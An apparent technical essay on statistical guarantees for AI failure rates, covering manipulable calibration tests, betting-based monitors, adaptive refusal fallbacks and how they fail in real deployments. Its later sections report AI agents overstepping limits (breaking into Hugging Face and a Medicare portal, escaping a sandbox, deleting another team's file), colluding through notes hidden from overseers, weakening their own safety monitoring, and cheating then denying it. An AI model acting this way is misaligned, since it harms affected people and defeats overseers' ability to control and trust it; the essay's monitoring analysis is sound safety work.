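In the long run, an informed forecaster can provably pass a calibration test by blending truthful forecasts, but not by exaggerating them. A developer may have good reason to blend. Suppose 10% of requests fail 5% of the time, the others fail 0.1% of the time, and a customer refuses to run any request with a forecast above 1%. A truthful developer would lose a tenth of the business. If the developer instead forecasts the average, 0.59%, for every request, the record is calibrated and the customer runs every request.

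Forecasts can agree with outcomes better than the true probabilities do. If a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each of 10,000 fair coin tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the predicted 5,000 by about 50. If the forecaster instead gives heads 100% after each head and 0% after each tail, the predicted total is within one of the actual number. Vovk calls this a puzzle because the true probabilities are surely more useful, but it is unclear what makes them better.

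In one of Perdomo and Recht's examples, the forecaster never looks at the data. Suppose a developer has to announce a limit on the harm before each run, and the limit should hold 90% of the time. The developer can announce the worst possible harm on nine runs out of ten and a limit below any possible harm on the tenth. The limit then holds exactly 90% of the time, however the system behaves.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

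*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) studies how far a stricter test than calibration can solve the problem. In its setting, the forecaster submits a theory, which gives a failure probability for the next run after every possible history. A reasonable test should rarely reject a true theory, so suppose a true one passes with probability at least 95%. The test is manipulable if a forecaster who knows nothing can choose a theory at random and still be very likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

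Many reasonable tests are manipulable. The argument treats the test as a contest in which the forecaster tries to pass and Reality tries to prevent it. If Reality had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could submit them as the theory and pass with probability at least 95%. Under suitable conditions, a minimax theorem shows that the forecaster can do almost as well moving first, as long as it chooses its theory at random. A single random method of choosing theories therefore passes with probability close to 95% on every sequence.

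Olszewski and Sandroni prove this for any test whose decision to accept a theory always rests on a finite number of outcomes, including every test with a fixed number of runs. Earlier work that they cite covers prequential tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, not those the forecaster would have made after other histories. Betting against announced prices is a prequential test. Choosing at random among several such tests doesn't help if the forecaster knows the odds of each being chosen.

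Suppose a regulator offers $1 million for failure forecasts but charges a $10 million penalty if a test with a 5% error rate rejects them. An expert who knows the true probabilities expects to make at least $0.5 million. If the test is manipulable, someone who knows nothing can expect to make almost as much even in the worst case, so the offer attracts uninformed forecasters as well as experts.

The forecaster needs to know how the test works, and Reality must not see the random choice before deciding the outcomes. The forecaster must also be free to announce any probabilities. A developer who claims a failure probability of at most 1% on every run doesn't have this freedom. If 5% of runs fail, no forecasts within that cap can match the record. The earlier bets against a fixed claim therefore still work, unless the developer can raise the forecast to 5% as the failures arrive.

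Restricting the permitted theories is therefore one way to prevent manipulation. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers theories in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. With an endless record, a prequential test can then separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. But order matters when an attacker learns from each attempt, so this restriction is hard to justify for a system under attack.

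Olszewski and Sandroni also construct a test that nobody can manipulate even if every theory is allowed. The tester fixes a list of sequences that includes a continuation of every finite record. Around each listed sequence, the test marks a set of very similar sequences to which the theory gives little probability. It repeats this at stricter and stricter levels, where the marked sets have a total probability of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The test rejects the theory if the outcomes fall in a marked set at every level, unless they match a listed sequence exactly. It rejects a true theory with probability zero, but any random method of choosing theories fails with probability one on each of a large class of sequences.

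The test in this form needs an endless record, though a modified version can reject a theory after finitely many runs. Both versions need the forecaster's complete theory, including forecasts after histories that never occur. A developer who revises prices in response to overnight news can't supply one. Olszewski and Sandroni show only that an ignorant forecaster can fail. They don't claim that such a forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

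Two other obstacles to manipulation may matter more in practice. In 2007, Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a prequential test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. Also, a forecaster can manipulate any one prequential test but not all of them at once, so it helps the tester to use a test that the forecaster can't foresee.

### Betting against a rival

A second forecaster can provide such a test. Before each run, both forecasters submit a probability of failure without seeing the other's. Someone then places the likelihood-ratio bet against the first forecaster, using the second forecaster's probability as the suspected rate and the first's as the claimed rate.

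Suppose half of all runs fail with probability 1% and the other half with probability 5%. One forecaster announces 3% every time and is perfectly calibrated. A second can tell the two kinds of run apart and announces the true probability for each. A bet against the first forecaster that uses the second's probabilities takes about 400 runs on average to reach 20 times its starting capital. Because the second forecaster's probabilities are correct, Ville's inequality gives a bet against them at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is therefore unlikely to be refuted, whatever the rival announces.

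The rivals' forecasts must stay sealed in their envelopes, because a forecaster who sees them can limit how much any rival wins. Perdomo and Recht describe a defensive forecaster who sees the forecasts of N rivals before choosing each of its own. They measure forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. On every sequence, the defensive forecaster's total log loss exceeds that of the best rival by at most ln N. A rival betting against the forecaster therefore can't turn a starting capital of 1 into more than N. With ten visible rivals, none can reach 20, even if one of them knows the true probabilities. If there is only one rival, the forecaster can copy its forecasts. A rival who applies a published formula to public data has the same problem, because anyone can work out its next forecast in advance.

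The contest also shows only which forecaster is better. If neither knows about a new attack, both may forecast a 0.1% chance of failure for a run that is certain to fail, and no money changes hands. Two teams at the same company may share blind spots, so a rival with different data and an interest in winning makes the test stronger. If one forecaster is better on some kinds of run and worse on others, the tests in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* can show which is ahead on average.

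### From the record to the next run

Suppose a developer's forecasts have been well calibrated for a year, and the developer now forecasts a 1% chance that the next run will fail. The record rules out some kinds of bad forecasting. For example, if 5% of the runs given a 1% chance of failure had failed, users would know not to rely on the new figure.

But the same record could come from a developer who understands the system, one who blends high and low risks, or an algorithm that only corrects its past errors. The probability that the next run will fail, given everything that has happened, could therefore be far from 1%. Perdomo and Recht argue more generally that past rates indicate future rates only if the process stays stable, and that no statistic calculated from past outcomes can establish that it will.

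If a developer keeps using a defensive algorithm, the guarantee for future runs covers how well the forecasts match the failures, not how many failures occur. If attackers find a prompt that works every time and use it on every run, the forecasts will climb towards 100% and stay calibrated. To reduce the number of failures, someone has to act on the forecasts, for example by switching to a safe fallback when they are high.

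## Holding the failure rate down with a safe fallback

An operator with a safe fallback can keep the average failure rate close to a target on every sequence of runs, whatever attackers do. The fallback is an action that cannot fail, such as refusing a request or passing it to a person. The operator must also learn the outcome of each answered run before the next one begins. The fallback is temporary, unlike a permanent halt, and the system starts answering again once enough safe runs have offset its excess failures.

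### The rule and its proof

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for prediction sets, which are ranges of values meant to contain the true outcome a stated share of the time. A prediction fails if the outcome falls outside the range, so a range that includes every possible value cannot fail. For a system that answers requests, refusing takes the place of this unlimited range. In the paper's tests on stock prices, ranges that did not adapt missed the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to their target failure rate.

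The operator keeps a caution setting a_t, and lower values mean more caution. With y_t equal to 1 if run t fails and 0 otherwise, the setting changes after each run by

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(target − y_t),

where γ is a positive step size. Whenever a_t is zero or below, the operator uses the fallback, so y_t is 0. While a_t is positive, the operator can use it in any way. For example, the system might answer only requests whose forecast failure probability is below a_t. The forecasts may be poor, because the proof doesn't depend on them.

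Let F_n be the number of failures in n runs. Adding up the changes over those runs makes all the settings in between cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves

a_(n+1) = a_1 + γ(target × n − F_n), and so F_n/n − target = (a_1 − a_(n+1))/(γn).

It remains to show that the setting can't fall far. It falls only after a failure, and a failure can happen only when the setting is positive. One failure lowers it by less than γ, so it never drops below −γ. Therefore

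F_n/n ≤ target + (a_1 + γ)/(γn).

Gibbs and Candès also prove a lower limit. In their problem, a setting above 1 produces an empty prediction set, which is sure to fail, so the same argument keeps the setting below 1 + γ. Together, the two limits give

|F_n/n − target| ≤ (max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ)/(γn).

With a target of 1%, a_1 = 0.01, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 runs, the right-hand side is one percentage point, so the failure rate is at most 2%. The upper limit alone gives a much tighter bound of 1.02%, or at most 101 failures. An operator worried about failures needs only this limit. The lower limit would require the system to fail on purpose after a long good record.

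### Choosing the step size

Dividing the setting by γ gives a balance measured in failures. With a 1% target, each run adds 0.01 to the balance and each failure subtracts 1. The step size determines how many failures a given setting can absorb. The table uses a target of 1% and a_1 = 0.01.

| Step size γ | Straight failures before the fallback starts, from a setting of 0.05 | Most failures in 10,000 runs | Two-sided limit on the failure rate |
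|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51 | 110 | 10.9% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 101 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 101 | 1.1% |

With a large step, the system reacts quickly but erratically. With γ = 0.1, one failure takes the setting from 0.05 to −0.049, and the system then refuses the next 50 requests, however harmless they are. With γ = 0.001, the same failure barely changes the setting, so an attacker has time to cause many more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the setting fairly stable while still letting it adapt. Their theory suggests larger steps when conditions change faster.

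### When the fallback is not quite safe

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) extend the rule to decisions such as a robot's movements in *Conformal Decision Theory*. A robot may be unable to change course at once, so they require only that the fallback's average loss be no higher than the target over any K consecutive runs. The limit on the failure rate becomes

target + (a_1/γ + K)/n.

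Suppose the fallback is a human reviewer who makes at most one mistake in any 100 consecutive cases. With K = 100 and the figures above, the limit on the failure rate is 2.01% over 10,000 runs instead of 1.02%. But if the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, an attacker who keeps the system on its fallback can hold the rate at 2% indefinitely.

Lekeufack and colleagues note that a safe action may not exist. Refusing to answer someone who describes a medical emergency could be the worst possible response, and an agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may leave the accounts inconsistent. If the operator counts these fallbacks as failures, as they probably should, the proof no longer holds.

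The fallback can also be an older system with a good record. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new, untested one may depart from it. They tested this on question answering and the design of biological molecules. Their guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover every sequence.

### Failures in bursts

A system that fails less often than its target builds up a balance that it can later lose all at once. In the example with γ = 0.01, the system could complete 9,899 runs without a failure and then fail 101 times in a row, and the average would still be within its limit.

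The simplest remedy is to cap the setting, so that good behaviour beyond some point earns nothing. If the setting can't rise above c, the same telescoping argument shows that any n consecutive runs contain fewer than

target × n + c/γ + 1

failures. With c = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, no 100 consecutive runs can contain more than six. The cost is that the system will refuse more often when a bad period comes, because it has less to draw on.

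Other methods adjust several settings at different speeds. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes one such method, by Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023), whose guarantee covers stretches of every length at once. No method can guarantee much about very short stretches, since a single failure in a stretch of one run is a 100% failure rate.

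### Failures concentrated on one group

Suppose 1% of requests concern a rare drug, and the system gets all of those wrong and all others right. Each failure lowers the setting by 0.0099, and the 99 successes around it together raise the setting by the same amount. The setting therefore has no net change, and the people asking about the drug never get the fallback.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025) saw a milder version of this in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. They used a related method to decide when language models should say "I don't know", with a target of 10% errors among the answers given. On streams that mixed two sets of questions, the error rate was about 16–21% on the harder set and 5–7% on the easier one.

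The operator can keep a separate setting for each group. If a request belongs to several groups, the system can follow the most cautious of their settings. A group's setting then falls only when it is positive, so the upper limit holds for every group. With a 1% target and the usual starting values, a group with 100 requests can have at most two failures.

This can lead to many refusals, because one bad group affects everyone who shares a request type with it. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) give a less restrictive method in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. Their method adds up a value for each group a request belongs to, and adjusts those values after each outcome. The proven limit on a group's excess failures grows like the square root of the total number of runs. For 10,000 runs that square root is 100, so the limit may be too loose to be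 useful for a group with only 100 requests. The errors in their experiments were much smaller than the limit.

All these methods need a list of groups in advance. If someone discovers a new kind of request that always fails, that group won't be on the list.

### Refusing almost everything

The guarantee counts each refusal as a success. Suppose an attacker controls all the traffic and can make every answered run fail. With the example's settings, the system fails twice, refuses 99 requests, answers one and fails, refuses another 99, and so on. Over 10,000 runs it gives 101 answers, all of them failures. The failure rate is 1.01%, which meets the guarantee, but the system has refused almost every request.

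An operator could meet the 1% target without checking any outcomes, by refusing 99 requests out of every 100. A useful system has to refuse the requests it would fail on, which depends on how well it can predict its own failures. The next table shows the fewest refusals that a system with a 5% failure rate needs to reach the 1% target.

| Ability to predict failures | At most 1% of all runs fail | At most 1% of answered runs fail |
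|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Refuse 4% | Refuse 4.04% |
| None | Refuse 80% | Refuse everything |

The 4.04% figure comes from a formula in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* by Kotte (2026). A system that fails at rate μ must refuse at least (μ − target)/(1 − target) of its requests to bring the failure rate among its answers down to the target. A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from news text with an average error of 24% would have to refuse at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% target.

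Kotte also tested the updating rule on language models after moving them from one dataset to another, where their average error was 40–84%. In 14 of 16 cases, the error rate among answered inputs exceeded the 10% target at every step size. The runs that kept average error over all inputs within the target refused 75–100% of inputs. However, the paper describes the update with its sign reversed, so that a failure lowers the confidence the system needs before it answers. If the experiments used that version, they are poor evidence about the correct rule. The minimum refusal rate holds either way because it follows from arithmetic.

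### Promising a failure rate among the answers

Users care about what fraction of the answers they receive are wrong, and several recent methods try to limit it. *CORA* (2026), for example, limits the rate of harmful actions among those a phone-operating agent carries out. But no such limit can hold on every sequence, because Reality moves last and can make every answered run fail.

Kotte proves a related result for operators who see outcomes only when the system answers, and recommends checking the refused answers too. A monitor that did this stayed within the target in all 16 cases above. Such checks help only if an answer's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on whether the system releases it. An attacker who can tell whether an answer will be released could behave well during the checks.

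Khosravi and Huo (2026) use betting to make this kind of promise in *Conformal Selective Acting*. Their example is a hospital whose contract says that at most 5% of the answers its AI assistant releases may fail an automatic check. An early cluster of failures would break the contract, so a good long-run average isn't enough. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, their method bets that answers above the threshold fail less than 5% of the time. It releases answers only after one of those bets has won enough. It was the only one of ten methods to stay within its limits in every test without refusing everything.

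The method starts slowly. With a 5% limit and 95% confidence, their betting formula requires about 2,500 checked answers without a failure before the system can release anything. It also assumes that answers with higher confidence are no more likely to fail, and that failure rates at each confidence level don't change too quickly. An attacker who finds a prompt that produces confident wrong answers would violate both assumptions. (If the check finishes before release, the hospital could simply withhold every answer that fails it.)

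Cho and Sun (2026) face the same difficulty with coding agents in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*. Their rule limits how often an agent releases code for tasks it can't solve reliably. It assumes the checker's scores on such tasks look no more favourable than its scores on a collection of past high-scoring failures. Code written to fool the checker could also break that assumption.

Lee and colleagues come closer to a guarantee against an adaptive attacker. Their system draws its confidence threshold at random for each question, and the attacker knows the history but not the current draw. In one test, GPT-5.4 answered 15,000 questions chosen by another AI model that was trying to make it fail, with a target error rate of 20% among its answers. The attacker began with only hard questions, which made the system refuse more and more. The attacker then mixed hard questions on which the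 system was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The error rate stayed below 20%.

The proven limit is much weaker than this result. Over 15,000 questions, it allows errors to exceed the target by about 11% of all questions. By the same formula, reducing that margin to 0.1% would take about 170 million questions. The margin is a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer, so a system that answers very few could get every answer wrong and still be within the limit.

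### Late and false reports

The proof also assumes that the operator learns each outcome promptly. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that these rules overshoot when results are late, because the system keeps answering until the correction arrives. If each outcome arrives 500 runs late, up to 500 extra failures can happen before the fallback starts, and the limit over 10,000 runs rises from 1.02% to about 6%.

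Unreported failures and false complaints can both do harm. If one failure in five goes unreported, the 101 reported failures in the example mean about 126 actual failures. If users report 2% of good answers as failures, a system with a 1% target must refuse about half of all requests even if it never fails, unless it can predict which answers they will complain about. Anyone who can file false complaints can therefore make the system refuse requests.

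Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) studied such errors in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*. When they reversed reports at random in an image-recognition task, the prediction sets grew much larger than necessary. One of their remedies is to ignore any report that must be false, such as one that the fallback failed. This stops false complaints from pushing the setting lower and lower, but it can't identify false reports about runs the system answered.

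### The rule as a move in the betting game

Perdomo and Recht derive a version of this method from defensive forecasting. They reuse the argument about E² from the previous section with the target in place of the forecast, so E is now the number of failures so far minus the number the target allows. E² grows slowly as long as 2E(y − target) is never positive. The two-sided version keeps this term negative by taking an action that cannot fail when E is positive and one that is sure to fail when E is negative. An operator who wants only an upper limit can leave out the deliberate failures. In the rule of Gibbs and Candès, the setting equals a_1 − γE, so the fallback starts once E reaches a_1/γ.

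Like Shafer and Vovk's law of large numbers, the result holds on every sequence. A defensive forecaster changes the price to keep Skeptic from getting rich. Here the price can stay at 1% because the operator changes the action instead, and because Reality has no choice of outcome on a fallback run.

Suppose Skeptic pays 0.01 per ticket and always buys one ticket per unit of capital, including on fallback runs. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, Skeptic's capital is at most e^(F_n − 0.01n). In the example, F_n − 0.01n stays below 1.99 however the attacker plays, so the capital never exceeds about 7.3.

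But a Skeptic who can see when the system is about to answer can bet only on the answers. If an attacker makes every answer fail, one such bet is enough to refute the per-run cap, even though the average failure rate is still close to 1%.

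## Checking the game against a real deployment

A halt rule with a threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. For a claimed failure rate of 1% and a bet on 2%, it also caps failures at 149 in 10,000 runs. Both guarantees depend on the rules of the game, and most deployments break some of those rules.

| Rule of the game | Does a deployment follow it? | What fails if it doesn't | What the operator sees | Can engineering repair it? |
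|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim comes before the outcome | It can | The cap, which rises with the claim | Capital that never grows, however many runs fail | Yes, with a dated claim |
| Records are true | Often not | The cap if failures go missing, the limit on false alarms if someone invents them | A clean record, or a halt with no real fault | Partly, because a scorer may not recognise a failure |
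| Each outcome arrives before the next bet | Rarely | The cap, and the limit on false alarms if the monitor scores runs in the wrong order | Low capital, then failures that date from weeks ago | Yes, at a cost in speed |
| Runs happen one at a time | Rarely | Both guarantees | A burst of failures, many of them after the alarm | Partly, because simultaneous runs may share a fault |
| Each harm has a known maximum | Not always | The cap still limits the count, but not the damage | Few failures and a large loss | Only where the operator can limit what the system does |
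| One system makes all the runs | No | Conclusions about the current version | A good average that hides a bad version | Yes for announced changes |
| The stop takes effect in time | Sometimes | The cap | Failures after the alarm | Yes, with regular tests |

Where engineering can't make a deployment follow a rule, the operator needs an assumption about the system instead.

### What the game already allows

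The game allows some behaviour that would invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Reality may see every bet, remember every earlier run and plan ahead. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

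If agents exchange notes between runs, the runs are not independent, so the ordinary bound from a clean test would not apply. The cap of 149 would still hold, even if the agents could read the halt rule and the current capital. Secrecy matters only when the operator reviews a random sample of runs.

### A claim made beforehand

The developer can follow this rule by publishing the claimed rate and the definition of failure before the runs begin. The monitor should publish its bets and threshold at the same time.

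Suppose a developer waits for 5,000 runs, counts 100 failures, and then claims a failure rate of at most 2%. That record can't refute the claim. If the developer had claimed 1% at the start, a monitor betting on 2% would have stopped the system by the 77th failure.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A failure claim would fit naturally into that documentation. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk.

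The claim also has to name the model and the tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an operator claimed 1% based on Astra's result and then ran Flash on the same tasks, a monitor betting on 2% would halt Flash after about eight runs.

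Naming the model alone is not enough, because an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see 25 times the average rate.

### Records that the system cannot change

A failure that nobody records counts as a success, so it lowers the monitor's capital instead of raising it. If no failures are recorded, the operator sees a perfect record.

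The system's own report is therefore a poor way to settle a bet. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

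An operator can protect the record by running the scorer on a separate machine, with passwords that the agent doesn't have, and by keeping a log that allows new entries but no edits to existing ones. The scorer also has to cover every run. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had closely watched only its "highest risk workloads" before it expanded its monitoring. A betting monitor with that coverage would support a claim only about those workloads.

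The game also needs a rule for runs that end without a verdict. Singh leaves such runs out of the statistics, and warns that the results may not cover all attempts if an attack affects which runs get a verdict. Suppose 1% of runs time out in normal use, and an attacker can make every failed run time out too. An operator who ignores timeouts will record no failures. Counting every timeout as a failure prevents this, but the claimed rate must then cover ordinary timeouts. A developer who had claimed a failure rate of 1% would need to claim about 2%.

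These measures protect a verdict once someone has reached it, but they can't ensure that the scorer recognises a failure. The operator therefore has to assume or estimate how many failures the scorer misses, as with human reviewers of logs.

### Outcomes that arrive late

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The agency's security staff first saw the email the next day, 84 days after the breach.

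For most of that time, a monitor with the same information would have shown nothing wrong. Any run still awaiting a correct verdict may be a failure, so the true cap is the original cap plus the number of such runs when the system stops.

Late outcomes can also cause false alarms if the monitor scores runs in the order their results arrive. Suppose failures show up within a minute but successes take an hour to confirm. A system that fails on exactly 1% of runs starts 500 of them, and the five failures are the first results to come in. After five failures in a row, the monitor's capital reaches 32, and the monitor halts the system even though its failure rate is acceptable.

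The monitor can avoid this by counting each unsettled run as a success for the time being. In the example, its capital is then

2^5 × (0.98/0.99)^495, or about 0.21.

With a constant bet on failure, later verdicts can only raise the capital for those 500 runs, so if it reaches 20 while some runs are unsettled, it would also have reached 20 with every verdict in. Late outcomes therefore don't increase the chance of a false alarm, as long as each run's failure probability stays within the claim given the outcomes of all runs that started earlier, including those still in progress. For the cap, by contrast, the safe course is to count every unsettled run as a failure.

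Some verdicts are late because the runs are long. OpenAI notes that a model's actions may unfold over hours, days or weeks. In one of its examples, a model took an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then uploaded work to a public website. An operator could divide long runs into shorter ones, such as an hour each, and score each one separately. But some failures will be visible only at the end of the full run because, as OpenAI also points out, checks on individual actions no longer show what a long series of actions is for.

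### Thousands of runs at once

A popular service handles many requests at the same time. Suppose 1,000 runs are in progress when the alarm sounds, and the operator can't abort them. All of them may fail, so the cap rises from 149 to 1,149. If nobody is attacking and runs fail 1% of the time, about 10 of the 1,000 should fail on average. But an attacker with a prompt that always works can send it to 1,000 sessions at once. A new monitor will sound the alarm at the fifth verdict, and the other 995 runs will fail anyway.

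The simplest repair is to limit the number of unsettled runs. With a limit of 50, the system can fail at most 199 times. If each run takes an hour to settle, the limit also restricts the service to 1,200 runs a day.

An operator can keep the original cap of 149 by calculating, before each run, what the capital would be if every unsettled run failed, and waiting if the result is 20 or more. Under this rule, a new monitor allows five runs at once. After 1,000 clean runs it allows 19, because the capital has fallen and it would take more failures to raise it to 20. This may suit an agent that makes a few large bank transfers a day, but the operator of a chatbot with thousands of simultaneous users would have to accept a higher cap.

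Parallel runs also weaken the limit on false alarms. In the game, the developer claims that each run fails with probability at most 1% given everything that happened before it. When 1,000 runs start together, the developer may be claiming this only given the results already in at the start.

Suppose a system works in batches of 1,000 runs, and a search tool shared by all the runs breaks in 1% of the batches. Every run in a bad batch fails, and no others do. The developer's claim is true of each run at the moment it starts, but a monitor that multiplies its capital run by run will raise an alarm in the first bad batch. The chance of at least one bad batch in the first ten is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, almost twice the permitted 5%.

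The monitor can restore the limit by treating each batch as a single round. It spreads its stake equally over the runs, buying 50 tickets in total per unit of capital, so a batch multiplies the capital by

1 + 50 × (share of runs that failed − 0.01).

If every run has at most a 1% chance of failing, the expected share of failures is at most 1%, however strongly the runs depend on one another. The expected value of the multiplier is therefore at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies again. In the example, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten batches falls to about 2%.

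This protection makes the monitor slower. If 5% of runs fail in every batch, the capital triples with each batch and reaches 27 after three batches, or 3,000 runs. Betting run by run on a suspected rate of 5% would take about 100 runs on average. The monitor also has to let each batch finish before reading the capital. Otherwise it could avoid losses by stopping whenever a batch was going badly for Skeptic, and the limit of 5% would no longer hold.

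A service that starts new runs continuously has no natural batches. Its operator can either group runs and pause between groups, or assume that runs in progress at the same time don't share faults that would push the failure probability above the claimed rate. Separate tools and servers make this assumption more plausible, but all the runs still use the same model.

### Harms of different sizes

The monitor adds 1 to its count whether an agent gets a date wrong or breaks into a government portal. The operator can sometimes limit the harm from each failure. If an agent that buys supplies can spend no more than $1,000 per run, 149 failures can waste at most $149,000. Without such a limit, capping the number of failures does not cap the total harm.

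### One name, many versions

Reality may change in any way during the game, so the cap on total failures still holds after an update to the system, as long as the operator carries the capital forward. But a record built up by old versions is weak evidence about a new one. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent's behaviour can drift with its memory, its updates and changes in the work around it. They reviewed 262 papers relevant to the validation of AI agents and found that only 14 focused on whether evidence stays valid over time.

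Developers often try a new version on a small part of their traffic. Suppose the old version fails on 0.5% of runs, and the new one, which handles 5% of runs, fails on 10%. The overall failure rate is 0.975%, which is within the developer's claimed rate of 1%. A monitor that pools all the runs and bets on a failure rate of 2% loses money in the long run and will probably never raise an alarm, even though the new version fails ten times as often as the developer claims.

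The operator can reserve half the starting capital for an account that bets only on the new version's runs, but has to do so beforehand. With a bet on 2%, this account would bring the total to 20 after an average of at most about 73 of those runs.

The claim should therefore list the changes it covers. Medical regulators already ask for something similar. As Mirto and colleagues note, the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on change control plans for devices that use AI. Before modifying a device, the manufacturer describes in the plan what it will change and how it will check the changes.

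Other changes are unannounced. An agent accumulates memories, a website it reads gets a new layout, or a supplier replaces the model without changing its name. The operator can't open an account on the date of a change nobody has noticed, although the staggered accounts used for long-running monitors help. To claim that the current system is as safe as last month's, the operator has to assume that nothing important has changed.

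Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, deal with change differently. They treat risk as hidden quantities attached to a system's data, hardware and models, and continually estimate those quantities from the system's behaviour. The estimates might show an operator which part to repair, which Skeptic's capital can't do. But their guarantees depend on explicit assumptions, including a probability model of how the system behaves, and an attacker has no reason to conform to that model.

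### A stop that takes effect in time

The cap also assumes that the system stops when the alarm sounds. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Employees shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

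OpenAI has since described a faster system. *Control Room*, published in November 2026, says the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. A monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because that software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions.

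If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request by default. This protects the cap, since no job can continue without a working stop. But anyone who can disable Control Room can also halt all the research that depends on it.

The 35-second figure applies to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* deals separately with research, internal deployment and external deployment, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have their own shutdown procedures. An operator who builds a product on one of these models can't assume the product would stop as quickly.

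The next table shows how many runs a system would start during some of these delays if it started one per second. All of those runs could fail before the stop took effect.

| Delay | Length | Runs started meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Order to halt, at most, in Control Room | 35 seconds | 35 |
| First outside query to alert, 20 September | About 12 minutes | 720 |
| Alert to manual stop, 20 September | About 2.5 hours | 9,000 |
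| Medicare breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | 4.7 million |

The delays add up, so a fast stop is of limited use if detection is slow. If stopping had taken 35 seconds, the September total would have fallen from about 9,720 runs to 755, nearly all of which would have happened before the alert. Stopping that quickly would have made almost no difference to the Medicare total.

The September failure also shows why operators have to test a stop before they need it. Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. If a stop works in all 59 of 59 drills, the operator can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, provided real alarms resemble the drills. The cap then no longer holds on every sequence, only on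 those where the stop works.

A company may also be unable to reach every copy of its model. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the company may not control. And stopping a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email. A program that an agent started on somebody else's server can also keep running after the agent stops.

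## Rare and irreversible failures

Some failures are so harmful that even a rate of one in a million is too high. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

### Millions of clean runs

The clean-run bound requires about 3 million runs without a failure to show that the average failure probability was below one in a million. The last column of the table assumes independent runs with a constant failure rate.

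| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Chance of no failures in 100,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 99% |

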